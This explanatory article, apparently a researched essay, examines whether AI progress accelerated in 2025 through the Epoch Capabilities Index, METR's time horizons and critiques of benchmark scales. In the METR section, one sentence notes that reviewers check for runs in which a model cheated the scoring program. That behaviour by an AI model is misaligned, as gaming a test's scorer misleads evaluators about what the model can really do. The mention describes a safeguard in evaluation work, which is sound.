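# Was AI progress accelerating or slowing in 2025?

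## The disagreement about 2025 and what "accelerating" means

Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, improved in 2025 by almost any measure, but people who follow the field closely disagreed about how much, and about whether improvement was speeding up or slowing down. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that collects data on AI, wrote in its review of the year that leading tests showed capabilities accelerating. MIT Technology Review named a package of articles *Hype Correction*, after its term for the resetting of expectations that year, when some people had begun to ask whether AI was improving life in any meaningful way. At a workshop in December 2025, Gleave (2025) said in *AI in 2025: Faster Progress, Harder Problems* that people drew opposite conclusions from the year's charts. Some concluded that AI would soon match human workers at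 a computer, and others that the tests had severe limits. He found both views plausible.

Opinion also moved a great deal within the year, which suggests that it is a poor guide to the underlying pace of progress. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, the podcast host Wiblin (2026) traced the swing through forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people do. At the start of 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a strong form of AGI in July 2031. About a year later, they expected it in November 2033. Enthusiasm had returned by the time Wiblin published the episode, and in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) he called the earlier episode possibly the worst-timed thing he had ever put out.

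People disagreed partly about the facts, but much of the dispute came from using "accelerating" for several claims that can each be true or false independently.

### How developers build and test a language model

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first set those numbers by pretraining, in which the model predicts each next word or fragment of a word in an enormous quantity of text, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers to improve the predictions. All later training is called post-training, and it includes fine-tuning on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. Post-training of this kind turned text predictors into assistants that follow instructions, and what they learned carried over surprisingly well to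 nearly everything users asked for. Wiblin thinks this success led people to expect the same from the next technique.

That technique was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model makes many attempts at tasks that a program can check, such as maths problems with known answers or code that must pass tests, and training reinforces what it did in the successful attempts.

RLVR helped to produce reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024. Gleave notes that Google, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed quickly, so in December 2025 such models had been widely available for only about a year. Running a finished model on a question is called inference, and a long chain of thought requires more computation at this stage. A reasoning model can therefore beat its predecessor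 because it reasons better or because it uses more computation on each question, which is known as inference scaling. Most published scores don't separate these two effects.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. SWE-bench, for example, consists of real programming problems. In Gleave's account, the coding agent Devin solved about 14% of them in March 2024, and the best models of November 2025 solved 74%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, models went from barely better than guessing to 90% or above. At that level, scores flatten because few questions are left that models get wrong, even if the models are still improving. This is one reason researchers now combine many benchmarks into a single index. They usually plot the frontier, which is the best score that any released model has reached by a given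 date.

### Pace, acceleration and one-off jumps

The pace of progress is how much a capability measure rises in a year. Acceleration is an increase in that pace. A one-off jump is a sudden rise in the measure itself, after which the pace may be the same as before. Four invented measures, each starting at 100 points, show the difference.

| Invented measure | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Gain in each year |
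|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady and fast | 100 | 115 | 130 | 145 | 160 | 15, 15, 15, 15 |
| One change of pace | 100 | 108 | 116 | 131 | 146 | 8, 8, 15, 15 |
| One-off jump | 100 | 108 | 116 | 136 | 144 | 8, 8, 20, 8 |
| Accelerating throughout | 100 | 105 | 113 | 124 | 138 | 5, 8, 11, 14 |

The steady measure gained 15 points in year 4, which tied for the largest gain of any measure that year. The accelerating measure gained only 14. Someone looking at the steady measure's five numbers would be right to call year 4 a year of rapid progress but wrong to conclude that progress was speeding up.

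The measure with one change of pace can cause disagreement. Its pace in year 4 is nearly double that in year 2 but the same as in year 3. Both comparisons are correct, so whether progress was accelerating in year 4 depends on which earlier period it is compared with.

At the end of year 3, the measure with the one-off jump looks best, with a gain of 20 points. The difference appears only in year 4, when its gain returns to the old pace of 8. Even then, averaging the last two years would hide the difference, because this measure gained 14 points a year and the measure whose pace had really risen gained 15. Telling a jump from a lasting change of pace takes several data points after the event. Observers in 2025 had few, because they were looking at models released within a year or so of the first reasoning model.

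This arithmetic doesn't test the further claim that the gains were broad. The average of four test scores rises by 10 points if every score rises by 10, or if two coding scores rise by 20 and the two scores for other skills stay the same.

### Why "exponential" does not mean "accelerating"

Much of the talk of exponential progress came from one measure, the nonprofit METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes successfully half the time.

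Suppose a time horizon of 4 minutes doubles every year: 4, 8, 16, 32, 64. Counted in minutes, the yearly gains are 4, 8, 16 and 32, and the curve bends ever more steeply upward. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same distance, the values become 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 (the powers to which 2 must be raised), and the curve is a straight line. In general, if the horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months it is

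H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d), so that log₂ H(t) = log₂ H₀ + t/d.

The slope of that line is 1/d doublings a month, so it stays constant as long as the doubling time does. Exponential growth is therefore steady growth on this scale, and acceleration means that the doubling time gets shorter. This makes a large difference in practice. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows by a factor of about 3.3 in a year, while one that doubles every four months grows by a factor of eight.

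Progress can also be measured in minutes rather than on a logarithmic scale, but then any exponential trend accelerates every year, so the word "accelerating" would not distinguish 2025 from other years. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore takes the logarithm of METR's figures, which puts them on a roughly straight line, before testing whether the line bends.

### The main readings of the year

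The most bullish reading is that capabilities were growing broadly and exponentially, as they had for years. Its best-known proponent is Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. In a January 2026 essay that Lockwood excerpts, he described a "smooth, unyielding increase" in AI's cognitive abilities, even as public opinion keeps swinging between excitement about breakthroughs and claims that AI has hit a wall. He also told the podcaster Patel that exponential growth had gone about as he expected. Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher known for the game-playing systems AlphaGo and MuZero, argued similarly. According to PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data*, he compared talk of an AI slowdown to the early weeks of COVID-19, when commentators treated a pandemic as unlikely although the exponential trend already made it obvious.

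Taken literally, this reading implies that progress did not accelerate in 2025, because it stayed on the same curve as before. Amodei expects progress to speed up later, when AI systems help to build their successors. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him granting that continued exponential progress is "not certain", though he points to a record of about a decade. Because he sells the technology, his conclusion would be more convincing if people who do not sell it also reached it.

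Epoch AI's data support the view that the pace of progress rose once, in 2024, and then held. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the frontier score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, though the estimates from before 2023 are shaky. This pattern matches the second row of the invented table almost exactly. It shows how Epoch AI, in a review of 2025, could write that capabilities were "accelerating" even though the pace in its own data changed in spring 2024. The April 2026 analysis complicates this slightly, since it finds both a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived and a trend two to three times as steep among those models. Wiblin, looking back in July 2026, thought the faster trend had continued to that day. He judged that even on the most pessimistic analysis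 of the data, AI in late 2025 was advancing as fast as it ever had.

A more sceptical view is that the scores are real but reflect narrow progress. Companies trained models heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer, and the models improved at both. Many people in the industry had hoped that these skills would carry over to messier work. Wiblin said in January that this mostly had not happened, and that the new models were far better at logic and code but still could not book a flight or organise an event. He attributed agents' improvement at the end of the year to direct training on such tasks. Epoch AI is also somewhat cautious about its own result, because the three measures on which it found acceleration lean heavily towards mathematics and programming.

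Another view is that the boost was real but temporary. Its main proponent is the philosopher Toby Ord, whose analyses Wiblin summarises. Models before late 2024 had almost no time to think, so developers could afford to increase thinking time to a minute per question, but going on to ten minutes, and then a hundred, would take more chips than the world had. RLVR also started from nearly nothing and needed vast computation for each further gain. If most of the improvement came from these two sources, it would look like a faster pace while the scaling lasted and like a one-off jump afterwards.

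Wiblin was not sure he believed the argument even as he presented it. Developers had run into diminishing returns before, first with pretraining and then with training on human feedback, and each time had found something else to scale. By July he had also come to believe that inference scaling had mattered less than people thought.

These readings overlap more than the tone of the debate suggests. A person can consistently believe that the pace nearly doubled in 2024, that it did so mainly in mathematics and programming, and that thinking time accounts for much of the increase. The readings conflict on two points. Amodei's claim of a broad increase is incompatible with the view that gains were confined to what companies trained for, and scores on untrained tasks are relevant evidence. The claim that the change of pace will last is incompatible with the view that the boost will fade. Evidence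 from 2025 could not settle that second dispute, because both views predict the same results for 2025 and differ about 2026.

The measurements above are all incompatible with the blunter claim, which circulated outside the industry, that the release of GPT-5 in August 2025 was a failure and progress had more or less stopped. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5 was in the middle of the faster trend.

### Gavin Leech's case for both sides

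The most useful assessment from the time is Leech's *AI in 2025: gestalt* (2025), the December editorial to a yearly survey of AI safety research. It lists arguments for and against the claim that capabilities grew faster than the trend, though Leech labels the piece as subjective impressions.

On the sceptical side, he thinks distinct new abilities arrived more slowly than in 2024, which he calls an insanely fast year. Pretraining runs kept growing but produced smaller gains. He estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used about ten times the training computation of Meta's Llama 3 405B, yet models with apparently smaller pretraining runs and better post-training beat both. He attributes this to cost and does not think bigger models had stopped working. Giant models were too expensive to serve, and post-training was about 30 times more efficient at the margin. He considers it still unclear, after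 two years of trying, whether RLVR, which trains models on checkable tasks, helps with uncheckable ones. He also suspects that rising scores reflect an unknown mix of real improvement, leaked test questions and narrow training.

By contrast, the three measures he distrusts least (Epoch AI's index, METR's time horizons, and a set of ability profiles called ADeLe) show progress in 2025 that was at least as fast as in the whole preceding era of language models. But he describes a different trend for each. The index rises in a straight line, the time horizon grows exponentially, and the ability profiles slow after o1 from exponential or faster growth to roughly linear growth. All three therefore show a high pace of progress, but they differ on whether that pace was rising.

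Leech adds that companies probably had more capable models than the ones they released. Developers served cut-down versions to save money and kept back experimental models that excelled at international mathematics and programming contests. In May, he began using language models for actual work, mostly because AI search agents had become better than Google, which had deteriorated.

He concludes that AI became "much more impressive but not proportionally more useful". Models improved at what companies had explicitly optimised, such as coding, vision and benchmarks, but not hugely at the rest. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had said nearly the same thing, in a line that Wiblin repeats: models were becoming impressive as fast as predicted by people who expect AGI soon, but useful only as fast as predicted by those who expect it late.

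The favourable numbers did not change Leech's view, because companies are under such pressure to raise them. He suggests that both camps could be right if the leading companies had turned most of their effort to automating AI research and kept some of the results unreleased. Outsiders would then have seen better coding and not much else. They cannot easily check this explanation, because the best evidence would be models that only the companies can run.

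## Combined benchmark scores: the Epoch Capabilities Index

Much of the evidence that the pace of progress rose in 2024 comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines dozens of benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch AI built it because a single benchmark tends to saturate within one to three years, which is too short to tell a lasting change of pace from a one-off jump.

Three maths tests illustrate the problem. GSM8K contains school word problems, OTIS Mock AIME imitates a selective American school contest, and FrontierMath has much harder problems, up to research level. In March 2023, GPT-4 solved 92% of GSM8K and 1% of OTIS Mock AIME. In August 2025, GPT-5 solved 91% of OTIS Mock AIME and 27% of FrontierMath. Someone following only GSM8K would have seen progress stop in 2023, and someone following only FrontierMath would have seen almost none before the end of 2024.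 Epoch AI points out that tests fail at the bottom of their range as well as at the top, because a bad model and a much worse one both score zero.

### How the index joins its benchmarks

The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper on which Epoch AI worked with researchers at Google DeepMind. It resembles item response theory, a branch of statistics that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. The standard formula is

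probability of success = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty, measured on the same scale. The slope a describes how sharply the item separates test-takers just below its difficulty from those just above it. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A test-taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of success.

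In a school exam, an item is a single question. The ECI treats a whole benchmark as one item, so the formula predicts the share of the benchmark's questions that a model answers correctly.

Suppose a maths benchmark has b = 138 and a = 0.3. These round numbers are illustrative, but they give predictions close to models' actual scores on OTIS Mock AIME. For a model with an ability of 130, a(θ − b) is 0.3 × (−8) = −2.4, and σ(−2.4) is 0.083, so the formula predicts a score of about 8%. The table compares four such predictions, based on ability estimates from an early version of the index, with the scores Epoch AI published.

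| Model | Ability θ | a(θ − b) | Predicted score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | −2.4 | 8% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 138.0 | 0.0 | 50% | 53% |
| o3 | 144.3 | 1.9 | 87% | 84% |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 3.6 | 97% | 87% |

The first 8 points of ability raise the predicted score by 42 percentage points. Another 8 points above GPT-5's 150 would raise it by only 2 percentage points, because the predicted score is already close to its maximum.

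We can also use the formula to estimate θ from a model's score on a single test. OpenAI's o1 solved 73% of the real test, which gives a θ of 138 + ln(0.73/0.27)/0.3, or about 141.3. Epoch AI's estimate from all of o1's results was 140.8.

Nobody knows these values in advance, so a computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the observed scores. This works only because the benchmarks have some models in common. Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, has a score on GSM8K but not on OTIS Mock AIME, and the reverse is true of GPT-5. But GPT-4o mini has scores on both, 91% on GSM8K and 7% on OTIS Mock AIME, which shows how much harder the second test is. Many such links place old and new models on one scale.

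The data linking models to benchmarks are fairly sparse. An early version of the index used 1,123 results for 147 models on 39 benchmarks, at most a fifth of the possible pairings. Epoch AI only scores models with at least four benchmark results. Some results come from developers, who may pick flattering ones. To reduce this bias, Epoch AI also runs its own tests and collects scores from independent leaderboards.

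### What a point is worth

The formula depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would not change its predictions. Doubling them all and halving the slopes would not change the predictions either. Epoch AI therefore has to choose where the scale sits and how large its units are, which it does by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

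So GPT-5 is not 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet in any meaningful sense. A gain of 14 points a year also means nothing by itself. In the original paper's units, the frontier gained about 0.6 a year. But the ratio between two gains is the same in either unit, and the claim that progress sped up is based on such ratios. As a rough guide to size, Epoch AI found when it launched the index that 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon.

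Epoch AI also describes the scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Critics dispute this claim, which is much stronger than the choice of 130 and 150.

### The break in 2024

The December 2025 analysis covered 149 models released over four years, 17 of which set a new record. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the records, then a line with one bend, trying 5,000 dates for the bend. The best-fitting date was 8 April 2024. The line rose 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it.

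A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one because it has extra parameters. Epoch AI therefore compared them using AIC and BIC, two standard criteria that reward a close fit and penalise extra parameters. The bent line had lower (better) scores on both, with 43.6 against 48.8 on AIC and 47.0 against 50.4 on BIC. If both lines are considered equally likely at the start, the BIC difference implies odds of nearly six to one in favour of the bent line. When Epoch AI resampled the record-setting models 2,000 times, the bent line scored better on AIC in 90% of the samples and on BIC in about 80%.

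This is decent evidence that something changed, but the size and date of the change are uncertain. The 90% range for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the range for the date is March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch AI also left smooth exponential growth out of this comparison and tested other curve shapes only in later work.

A newer version of the analysis, which uses scores from 1 September 2026, compares reasoning models with other models instead of looking for a date when the pace changed. Epoch AI finds that reasoning models advanced the frontier by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. The December analysis put the slower pace at 8 points a year. The new estimate is lower probably partly because it starts with GPT-4 in March 2023, while the December estimate also included GPT-4's lead of about 7 points over GPT-3.5.

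The two lines also show a jump in September 2024, when o1-mini appeared. The line for reasoning models was then at 137.3 and the line for other models at about 132.6. The gap of nearly 5 points equals about nine months of progress at the older pace.

Progress behind the figure of 6 points a year was uneven, though. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023. In February 2024, the best model that Epoch AI classes as non-reasoning, Claude 3 Opus, scored 126.5. By February 2025, GPT-4.5 had reached 137.6, a gain of 11 points in a year. That gain makes it harder to attribute the whole change to long chains of thought, and it fits the April 2024 date, which falls five months before the first reasoning model. Epoch AI cautions that its split is not clean, because heavier reinforcement learning and more computation at inference arrived within the same few months.

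### Why 2025 was fast but not faster than 2024

A simpler calculation, with no fitted line, takes the best score at the end of each year in Epoch AI's September 2026 table and subtracts the best score at the end of the previous year.

| Date | Best model | Score | 90% range | Gain since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 | |
| End of 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 | 16.5 |
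| End of 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 | 12.4 |
| 1 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 | 7.4 in eight months |

The frontier rose by 12.4 points in 2025, about twice the older pace of 6 points a year. It rose more in 2024 because of the jump late that year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led with 130.0 until September 2024, so the frontier rose by less than 4 points in the first eight months of that year and by almost 13 in the last four.

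Progress in 2025 was large in total but came in smaller steps. Seven models set records, and each raised the frontier by less than 3 points, whereas o1 had raised it by 6. This may help explain why some people experienced 2025 as a run of incremental releases.

The error ranges are too wide to show that progress was slower in 2025 than in 2024. At the extremes of the scores' ranges, the gain could be anywhere from 10.9 to 22.9 points in 2024 and from 9.3 to 16.3 in 2025. Those extremes exaggerate the uncertainty, since three errors would rarely all line up. A rough calculation that treats the errors as independent puts the 2024 gain 4 points above the 2025 gain, give or take 6. Most of the uncertainty comes from GPT-4, whose range spans more than 9 points. The scores are therefore compatible with equal gains in the two years, and they do not support the claim that progress was faster in 2025.

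The scores are too uncertain to show whether the pace changed within 2025. In the September 2026 table, the frontier gained 4.8 points in the first half of the year and 7.6 in the second. In Epoch AI's December 2025 analysis, it gained 6.5 and then 5.2, so the index showed a slight slowdown at the time. Both comparisons depend on o3-pro's midyear score, which has a range of more than 5 points in either version. On the newer scores, the frontier gained 7.4 points in the first half of 2026, about the same as in the previous half-year.

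No model in the September table had beaten Claude Fable 5 since its release in June 2026. Epoch AI's trend line, extrapolated to mid-November, would give a new record-holder a score of about 168, with a 90% range of 164 to 174.

All these values are provisional because Epoch AI refits the whole index whenever new results arrive, so a model's score can change even if nobody has tested it again. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 159 and Claude Fable 5 scored 161, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. By September, their scores were 161.6 and 162.5. The set of benchmarks also changes. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported seven additions to the index in July.

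Refitting can even reverse a ranking. Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 2 points in the December 2025 scores but trails it by a fraction of a point in the September 2026 scores. A difference of a point or two is therefore weak evidence that one model is better. Refitting barely changed the yearly gains, which were 16.5 points in 2024 and 11.7 in 2025 in the December 2025 scores and almost the same in the newer scores.

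### Whether capability has a vertical axis at all

These calculations assume that every point on the index is an equal step. Gregory Lewis disputes this in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, where "y" means the vertical axis of a progress chart. He accepts that benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better, but argues that they cannot show how much better, which we would need to know to say whether progress is accelerating.

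METR's time horizon has the same problem: it accelerates when measured in minutes but rises steadily on a logarithmic scale. Yearly scores of 10, 20 and 30 look like steady progress, but their squares rise by more each year and their square roots by less. All three scales rank the models in the same order, so the ranking alone can't show which scale is right. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* similarly criticises people who plot scores over time and then analyse them mathematically to find speed-ups.

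The equal steps in the ECI are an assumption built into its S-shaped curve. Rising from 50% to 73% on a benchmark takes the same gain in ability as rising from 73% to 88%, which is 3.3 points with the slope of 0.3 used above. Lewis thinks that swapping one reasonable S-curve for another would make little difference to the broad trend. He is more troubled by the requirement that every benchmark's curve have the same shape, differing only in position and steepness. He sees no strong reason why chess puzzles, science questions and programming tasks should all fit that shape.

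Lewis then suggests how the 2024 break could be an artefact. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, and they concentrated on mathematics, coding and problems with many steps, where reasoning models do best. If the tests at the top of the scale measure mostly reasoning and those lower down measure a wider mix, "general capability" means something different at the top than it does lower down. Models that are especially good at reasoning would then seem to break away from the old trend. As evidence, Lewis calculates that benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones, and about twice as steep once he removes a statistical penalty that pulls the slopes together.

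The last figure allows a rough estimate of how much of the break the penalty could explain. Under the formula, the ability gain behind a given rise in score is inversely proportional to the slope. If the newer slopes are really twice as steep as the old ones but the index treats them as 1.5 times as steep, it overstates recent gains by about a third. Dividing the measured speed-up of 1.85 by 1.33 leaves about 1.4, so this error alone would shrink the break considerably but not remove it. The calculation does not address the more serious concern that the newer tests measure something different.

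METR's time horizons also began rising faster in 2024, but Lewis argues that this may not independently confirm the acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR's task collection combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and the best models moved from the first set to the second at about the time the trend changed. If the longer tasks show larger differences between models, steady progress would look faster once models reached them. Both measures could then share a flaw, because each switches to tests that demand more reasoning just as reasoning models arrive.

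The one exception among the four measures in Epoch AI's April 2026 report was WeirdML, where it found no acceleration. WeirdML is a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Lewis notes that it is a single benchmark and doesn't join older tests to newer ones, so under his theory progress on it should follow a straight line. Epoch AI suggests instead that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. It adds that it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a real acceleration. The result is consistent with all three explanations, which have very different implications for the pace of progress.

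### How much of the break survives

Several checks support the index. To test whether more frequent releases could be mistaken for faster progress, Epoch AI repeated its analysis using only the main numbered models of three large developers, and again with values filled in for the days between releases. Its broad conclusions held both times. It also built a separate mathematics index from answers to individual questions, rather than treating each benchmark as a single item, and found acceleration there too. The mathematics result is weaker evidence than it seems because, as Lewis observes, only one of that index's tests dates from before 2024.

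In simulated data, Epoch AI's method could reliably detect a doubling of the pace of progress within two or three months. But simulations cannot show that real benchmarks follow the assumed curves, and on real data the uncertainty about the date of the 2024 break spans 17 months.

Lewis agrees, in the discussion of *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, that models tend to improve across the board, which partly validates the idea of a general ability. When a reader proposed refitting the index using only benchmarks older than the models they score, he guessed that the speed-up would weaken only mildly. He has also allowed that a tilt towards reasoning might be appropriate if harder work demands more of it. His argument casts doubt on the size of the break, but it gives no positive reason to think that the pace stayed constant.

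A single score can hide differences in skill between closely matched models. In the scores that The Decoder reported, Claude Opus 5 trailed Claude Fable 5 overall but tied with it on software engineering. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index with human* rebuilds the index with four skill axes, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models. One reader of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* preferred the index to METR's time horizon as a guide to general capability because it draws on more data and more varied data. That breadth is an advantage, but a smaller one if the hardest benchmarks all reward similar skills.

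The objection could undermine the claim that the frontier moved about twice as fast after spring 2024 as before, because that claim compares scores at the lower and upper parts of the scale, which were measured largely with different tests. It doesn't support the claim that progress accelerated during 2025, because if newer benchmarks exaggerate recent gains, as Lewis suspects, the true gain in 2025 was smaller than 12.4 points.

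## How long a task AI can complete: METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon is expressed in human working time, a more familiar unit than the Epoch Capabilities Index uses. That time measures a task's difficulty, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works alone for two hours. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do.

### From timed experts to a trend line

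*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 automatically scored tasks. The easiest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person seconds. Converting data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and making a program that tests trading strategies run thirty times faster takes eight hours.

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and records how long they take. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. If METR has no usable times for a task, someone with relevant expertise estimates its length.

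The model then attempts each task several times, with tools for running code. The original paper used about eight runs per task, and METR's page for new results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes six. Each run counts as a success or a failure, and reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated the scoring program.

Next, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the task's length t:

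probability of success = σ(β(ln h − ln t)).

The function σ is the same as in the Epoch index, but here a task's difficulty comes from how long it takes humans rather than from the models' own scores. The fit gives each model a 50% time horizon, h, and a parameter, β, that describes how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. Setting the success probability to 80% gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β).

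Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took the values from METR's data file in October 2026, lists a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours and an 80% horizon of about 49 minutes for the model. The first is six times the second, which implies a β of about 0.77. With that β, the formula predicts that the model succeeds in 93% of attempts at ten-minute tasks and 29% of attempts at 16-hour tasks.

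A 50% success rate is an average over very different tasks. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. For models released from 2019 to early 2025, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% range of 166 to 240.

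### Doubling times and the choice of tasks

In January 2026, METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of 228 tasks. The table gives the doubling times in days, with 95% ranges where METR published them.

| Models released | Original 170 tasks | Revised 228 tasks | Growth per year at the revised rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 (162 to 223) | 196 | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 (129 to 211) | 131 (107 to 161) | 6.9-fold |
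| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 | 17-fold |

The later the starting date, the shorter the doubling time, which points to acceleration. But the figure of 89 days is based on few models and has no published range. The newsletter *AGI Progress Journal* estimated a doubling time of 100 days for the period since 2024 once it included the models of February 2026.

The revision also shows how much the result depends on the tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and edited 53, which raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimates for two versions of the older GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for the newer GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. These changes made the trend line steeper, although the models were the same.

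The doubling time is shorter on the revised tasks even when only two models are compared. Between the first GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon rose from 5.4 to 289 minutes on the original tasks, doubling every 172 days. On the revised tasks it rose from 3.5 to 320 minutes, doubling every 151 days. The doubling time for the full trend fell more, from 165 to 131 days, because that trend includes the other models whose estimates shifted. METR also fitted the two trends to slightly different sets of models and changed its testing software, though it found that the software change had a fairly small effect.

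METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The new doubling time barely falls within the old error range, but that range describes how far the estimate might move with an entirely new set of tasks, and these two sets share most of their tasks. A reasonable change in the choice of tasks shortened the measured doubling time by a fifth, so a claimed acceleration of that size could come from the tasks alone.

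METR made a further correction on 3 March 2026. Its fitting procedure had included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier models' horizons (METR, 2026). Metavert's current estimate of the doubling time since 2023 is about 129 days, with a range of 104 to 158. That is almost the same as the January figure, even though it includes models from early 2026.

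### How much one year can settle

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes in the January revision. Claude Opus 4.5 came out 273 days later with a horizon of 320 minutes. The horizon therefore doubled about 2.4 times (log₂(320/60)), or once every 113 days on average.

The doubling time is 119 days if we use the corrected horizon of about 294 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's stays at 60 minutes. The correction probably changed the older model's horizon very little. On the original tasks, that horizon was 56 minutes before the correction, and *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives it as about 55 minutes in March 2026.

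The error ranges matter far more than the correction. In January, METR estimated a time horizon of 32 to 106 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 170 to 729 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.

| Values used | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.5 | Doublings | Days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimates | 60 min | 320 min | 2.4 | 113 |
| Both at the low end | 32 min | 170 min | 2.4 | 113 |
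| Both at the high end | 106 min | 729 min | 2.8 | 98 |
| Slowest growth | 106 min | 170 min | 0.7 | 401 |
| Fastest growth | 32 min | 729 min | 4.5 | 61 |

The last two rows overstate the uncertainty. Kwa and colleagues point out that errors are highly correlated between models, because a set of tasks that happens to be easy for its length raises every model's horizon. They therefore trust the slope of the trend more than any single horizon. The correlation is weaker between models far apart in ability, since the longest tasks mainly affect the newer model's estimate.

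If we take the 60 minutes as exact, doubling every 196 days would have brought the frontier to 158 minutes by late November 2025, doubling every 131 days to 254 minutes, and doubling every 89 days to 503 minutes. The range for Claude Opus 4.5 narrowly excludes 158 minutes and easily includes the other two figures. Progress in 2025 was therefore probably faster than the long-run trend, but even on that assumption, this comparison can't show whether it was faster than in the years just before.

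Judging by earlier models, the pace seems to have risen in 2024. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes on the revised tasks, barely half a doubling above GPT-4, which came out 14 months earlier. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 60 minutes about nine months after GPT-4o, so the horizon doubled roughly every 80 days. Over the next nine months it doubled every 113 to 119 days, so progress was, if anything, slower. But if GPT-4o's true horizon was 10 minutes, the top of its range, the earlier doubling time becomes 111 days and the difference disappears. The Epoch index shows much the same pattern.

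A doubling of the time horizon may not represent the same improvement everywhere on the scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models, estimating from the data how task difficulty rises with the time humans need. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Much of the 2024 burst lies in that 2-to-30-minute range, so it might seem to reflect the scale rather than faster improvement in the models.

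However, Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to METR's published horizons. METR assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, which smooths over the flat stretch. So the chart seems to be better evidence of how ability on these tasks grew than of exactly how long a task each model could do, and the burst of 2024 still appears as a rise in ability.

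### What the tasks cover and how well METR knows their length

METR's tasks are mostly software tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and horizons in some other domains are far shorter. The people METR timed on these tasks lacked the background knowledge an employee would have. On a small set of repairs to METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A two-hour horizon therefore corresponds to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours.

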